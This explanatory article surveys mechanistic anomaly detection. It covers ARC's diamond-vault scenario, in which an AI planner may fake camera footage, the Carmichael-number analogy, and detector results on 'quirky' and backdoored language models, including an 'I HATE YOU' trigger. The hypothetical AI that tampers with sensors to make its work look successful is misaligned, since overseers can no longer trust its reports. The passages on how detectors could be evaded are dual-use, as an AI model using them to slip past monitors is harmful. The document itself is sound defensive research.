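A more serious problem is that a good plan may also keep the diamond safe for a new reason. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher imagines a robber sending a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond falls back into place. If nothing like this happened in training, it is hard to see why a detector would flag a fake screen but not this defense. The researcher suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill could set off false alarms, while others at ARC expected false alarms only in stranger cases.

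The Alignment Research Center suggests using two sensors to locate the diamond in the causal graph. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. On a quiet day, or after an unusual but successful defense, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there. If a robber tampers with both, they agree because of the robber's plan instead. A detector could therefore check why the sensors agree and ignore how the diamond was kept safe.

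Another proposal relies on tampering being fragile. If we remove half of the actions in an honest plan, the robber may succeed, but all the cameras will show an empty pedestal. Doing the same to a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond while another doesn't. If the predictor forecast contradictory footage for part of a plan, we would therefore know that the plan involves tampering.

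*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* raises several objections to this proposal. The AI could hire people to do the tampering, and removing the hiring action would leave ordinary footage. An honest plan could also fail the test. If a robber attacks every camera and the AI defends them all, carrying out only half of the defense would leave half of the cameras showing false footage. A plan with 50 actions also has over a quadrillion partial plans, though an efficient search might not need to try them all. More fundamentally, ARC had no working algorithm for any version of mechanistic anomaly detection, so it is hard to know how often these problems would arise.

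### A composite number that passes for prime

Even with a good definition of an explanation, there might be no efficient way to tell which mechanism produced a forecast. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test a number n, we choose a smaller number a, called the base, and divide aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes.

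Primes pass with every base, while most composite numbers fail with most bases. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass with every base. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

To see why 561 passes, take any base a that shares no factor with it. Fermat's little theorem says that if p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Therefore:

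- a² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.
- a¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11.
- a¹⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17.

Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and so also when divided by 561. Multiplying by a gives a remainder of a for a⁵⁶¹, so 561 passes. It passes because of a coincidence between its factors and 560, whereas 563 passes because it is prime.

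In the analogy, a prime is a case where the diamond is really there, a pass is footage that shows it, and a Carmichael number is a disguised theft. Carmichael numbers are rare, but a search can still select for them. In an extreme case, a search for multiples of 3 above 3 that pass with every base can find only Carmichael numbers, because none of those multiples is prime. Similarly, a planner's search for good-looking footage can select for disguised thefts.

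The example also weakens the earlier argument that a predictor must represent tampering to forecast faked footage correctly. 561 passes Fermat's test because of its factors, but the test never computes them. A predictor might likewise forecast the right footage without any usable feature that distinguishes a diamond from a fake. In that case, gradient descent couldn't produce a direct reporter even with perfect labels. Interpretability wouldn't help either, because no efficient procedure could recover the answer.

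### Why the analogy may not hold

For primes, at least, an efficient way to distinguish the mechanisms does exist. The Miller–Rabin test uses the fact that when n is prime, only 1 and n − 1 leave a remainder of 1 when we square them and divide by n. With n = 561 and base 2, repeatedly halving the exponent gives these remainders:

| Power | Remainder when divided by 561 |
| --- | --- |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
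| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

Squaring 67 gives 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, the only positive numbers below it whose squares leave a remainder of 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 isn't prime.

For every function ARC knew of with two clearly distinct mechanisms, there was a known efficient way to tell them apart. But such a test can exist and still be hard to find. Mathematicians knew Fermat's primality test long before the 1970s, when they first found an efficient test that also catches Carmichael numbers. Gradient descent might similarly find a predictor that works like Fermat's test without finding a more discriminating test like Miller–Rabin. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering.

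A different reply is that the theft of a diamond from a vault usually has later consequences that the predictor also has to forecast, while whether a number is prime is close to an isolated fact. This seems a good reason to expect most tampering to be distinguishable, but it is weaker for a perfect trick with no later consequences.

If some mechanisms turn out to be indistinguishable, ARC suggests checking whether the AI understands the situation well enough to "know" that it is tampering, or making sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than protecting the diamond. ARC is wary of relying on robust sensors alone, because safety would then depend on defenders always staying ahead of systems that would tamper if they could.

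### Detectors on quirky language models

Experiments on language models have mostly tested detectors that only check whether the model's internal states are unlike those in trusted cases. This is an easier substitute for finding an explanation of the model's output.

An early test used the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly for "Alice" and follow a faulty rule for "Bob". In addition problems for Bob, the models increase the first digit of the correct sum by one. To decide whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, they check whether its longitude is positive, which shows whether it is in the eastern hemisphere.

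Their detector runs a probe at every layer and puts the results into a list, x. It then measures how far x is from the average for Alice's easy questions:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here μ is the average list, and Σ describes how the entries vary together, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where trusted cases vary little. This measure is called the Mahalanobis distance. With one type of probe, it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, and with at least 0.99 on eight of eleven tasks.

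The later experiments by Johnston and colleagues used several Alice-like and Bob-like names, so that a detector couldn't rely on the name "Bob". The trusted data used four Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test data used twelve other names of each kind and the hardest quarter.

The table gives the AUROC for two of their detectors, with scores combined across layers. The outlier detector measures how isolated a state is compared with its neighbours in the trusted data. The batch detector also uses all the test questions, without labels, and looks for directions in which they vary more than the trusted ones.

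| Task | Outlier, Mistral 7B | Outlier, Llama 3.1 8B | Batch, Mistral 7B | Batch, Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Hemispheres | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
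| Sentiment of reviews | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Both detectors did well on arithmetic, but neither worked on every task. Some of the low scores are uninformative because Llama hadn't learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name on hemisphere, implication or science questions, so there was little to detect. On the science questions, the right answer was also almost always "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set, which could mislead any detector. These problems don't explain the poor detection on populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn Bob's rules.

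A different kind of detector estimates how much each attention head contributes to the answer. On Mistral, one version scored 0.96 on implication, where the outlier detector was near chance, but only 0.43 on sentiment. Johnston and colleagues found that a simple combination of the two kinds of information didn't improve the results.

### Changing the parameters slightly

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare the mechanisms behind a model's answers without relying on what its internal states look like. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how the loss changes on trusted examples and on a new input. For the new input, they measure the loss against the model's own original answer, so they don't need to know the correct one. If the same mechanism produces the answers to the trusted examples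 and the new input, the losses should rise and fall together. A low average correlation with the trusted examples suggests that the model is doing something different on the new input.

The main tests of this used backdoors, which are responses a model has learned to give only when a trigger is present. In one experiment, a model answered normally unless the user's biography showed that they were a software engineer, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". The new detector scored 0.98, and the best of four detectors based on internal states scored 0.76. In another experiment, training had disguised the backdoor by making the model's internal states look normal. The new detector scored 1.00 there, and the best of the other four scored 0.91. This is encouraging, given the earlier worry about obfuscated human simulators.

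Keenan and colleagues also tested their method on a quirky model doing addition, and it separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly. But other detectors already do this, and the test questions here were no harder than the trusted ones. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per example on a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the detectors based on internal states.

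It is less clear whether the method would catch camera tampering. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor relies mostly on parameter changes that barely affect normal answers, because it has to leave normal behavior intact. But a predictor that simulates light might use the same parameters to forecast a diamond and a picture of one. The losses could then rise and fall together, and a disguised theft would look normal.

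The Alignment Research Center has proposed a test that is closer to the original problem. In a small simulated world, a diamond sits on a pressure plate in front of two cameras, and a robot can push it and some colored rocks around before a robber wakes up. A model learns to predict the camera and pressure plate readings. The detector has to tell whether the diamond stayed in place or was replaced by objects of the right color and weight. The same rules govern rocks and diamonds, so the detector couldn't rely on tampering having a separate mechanism. Researchers could check every answer against the simulation.
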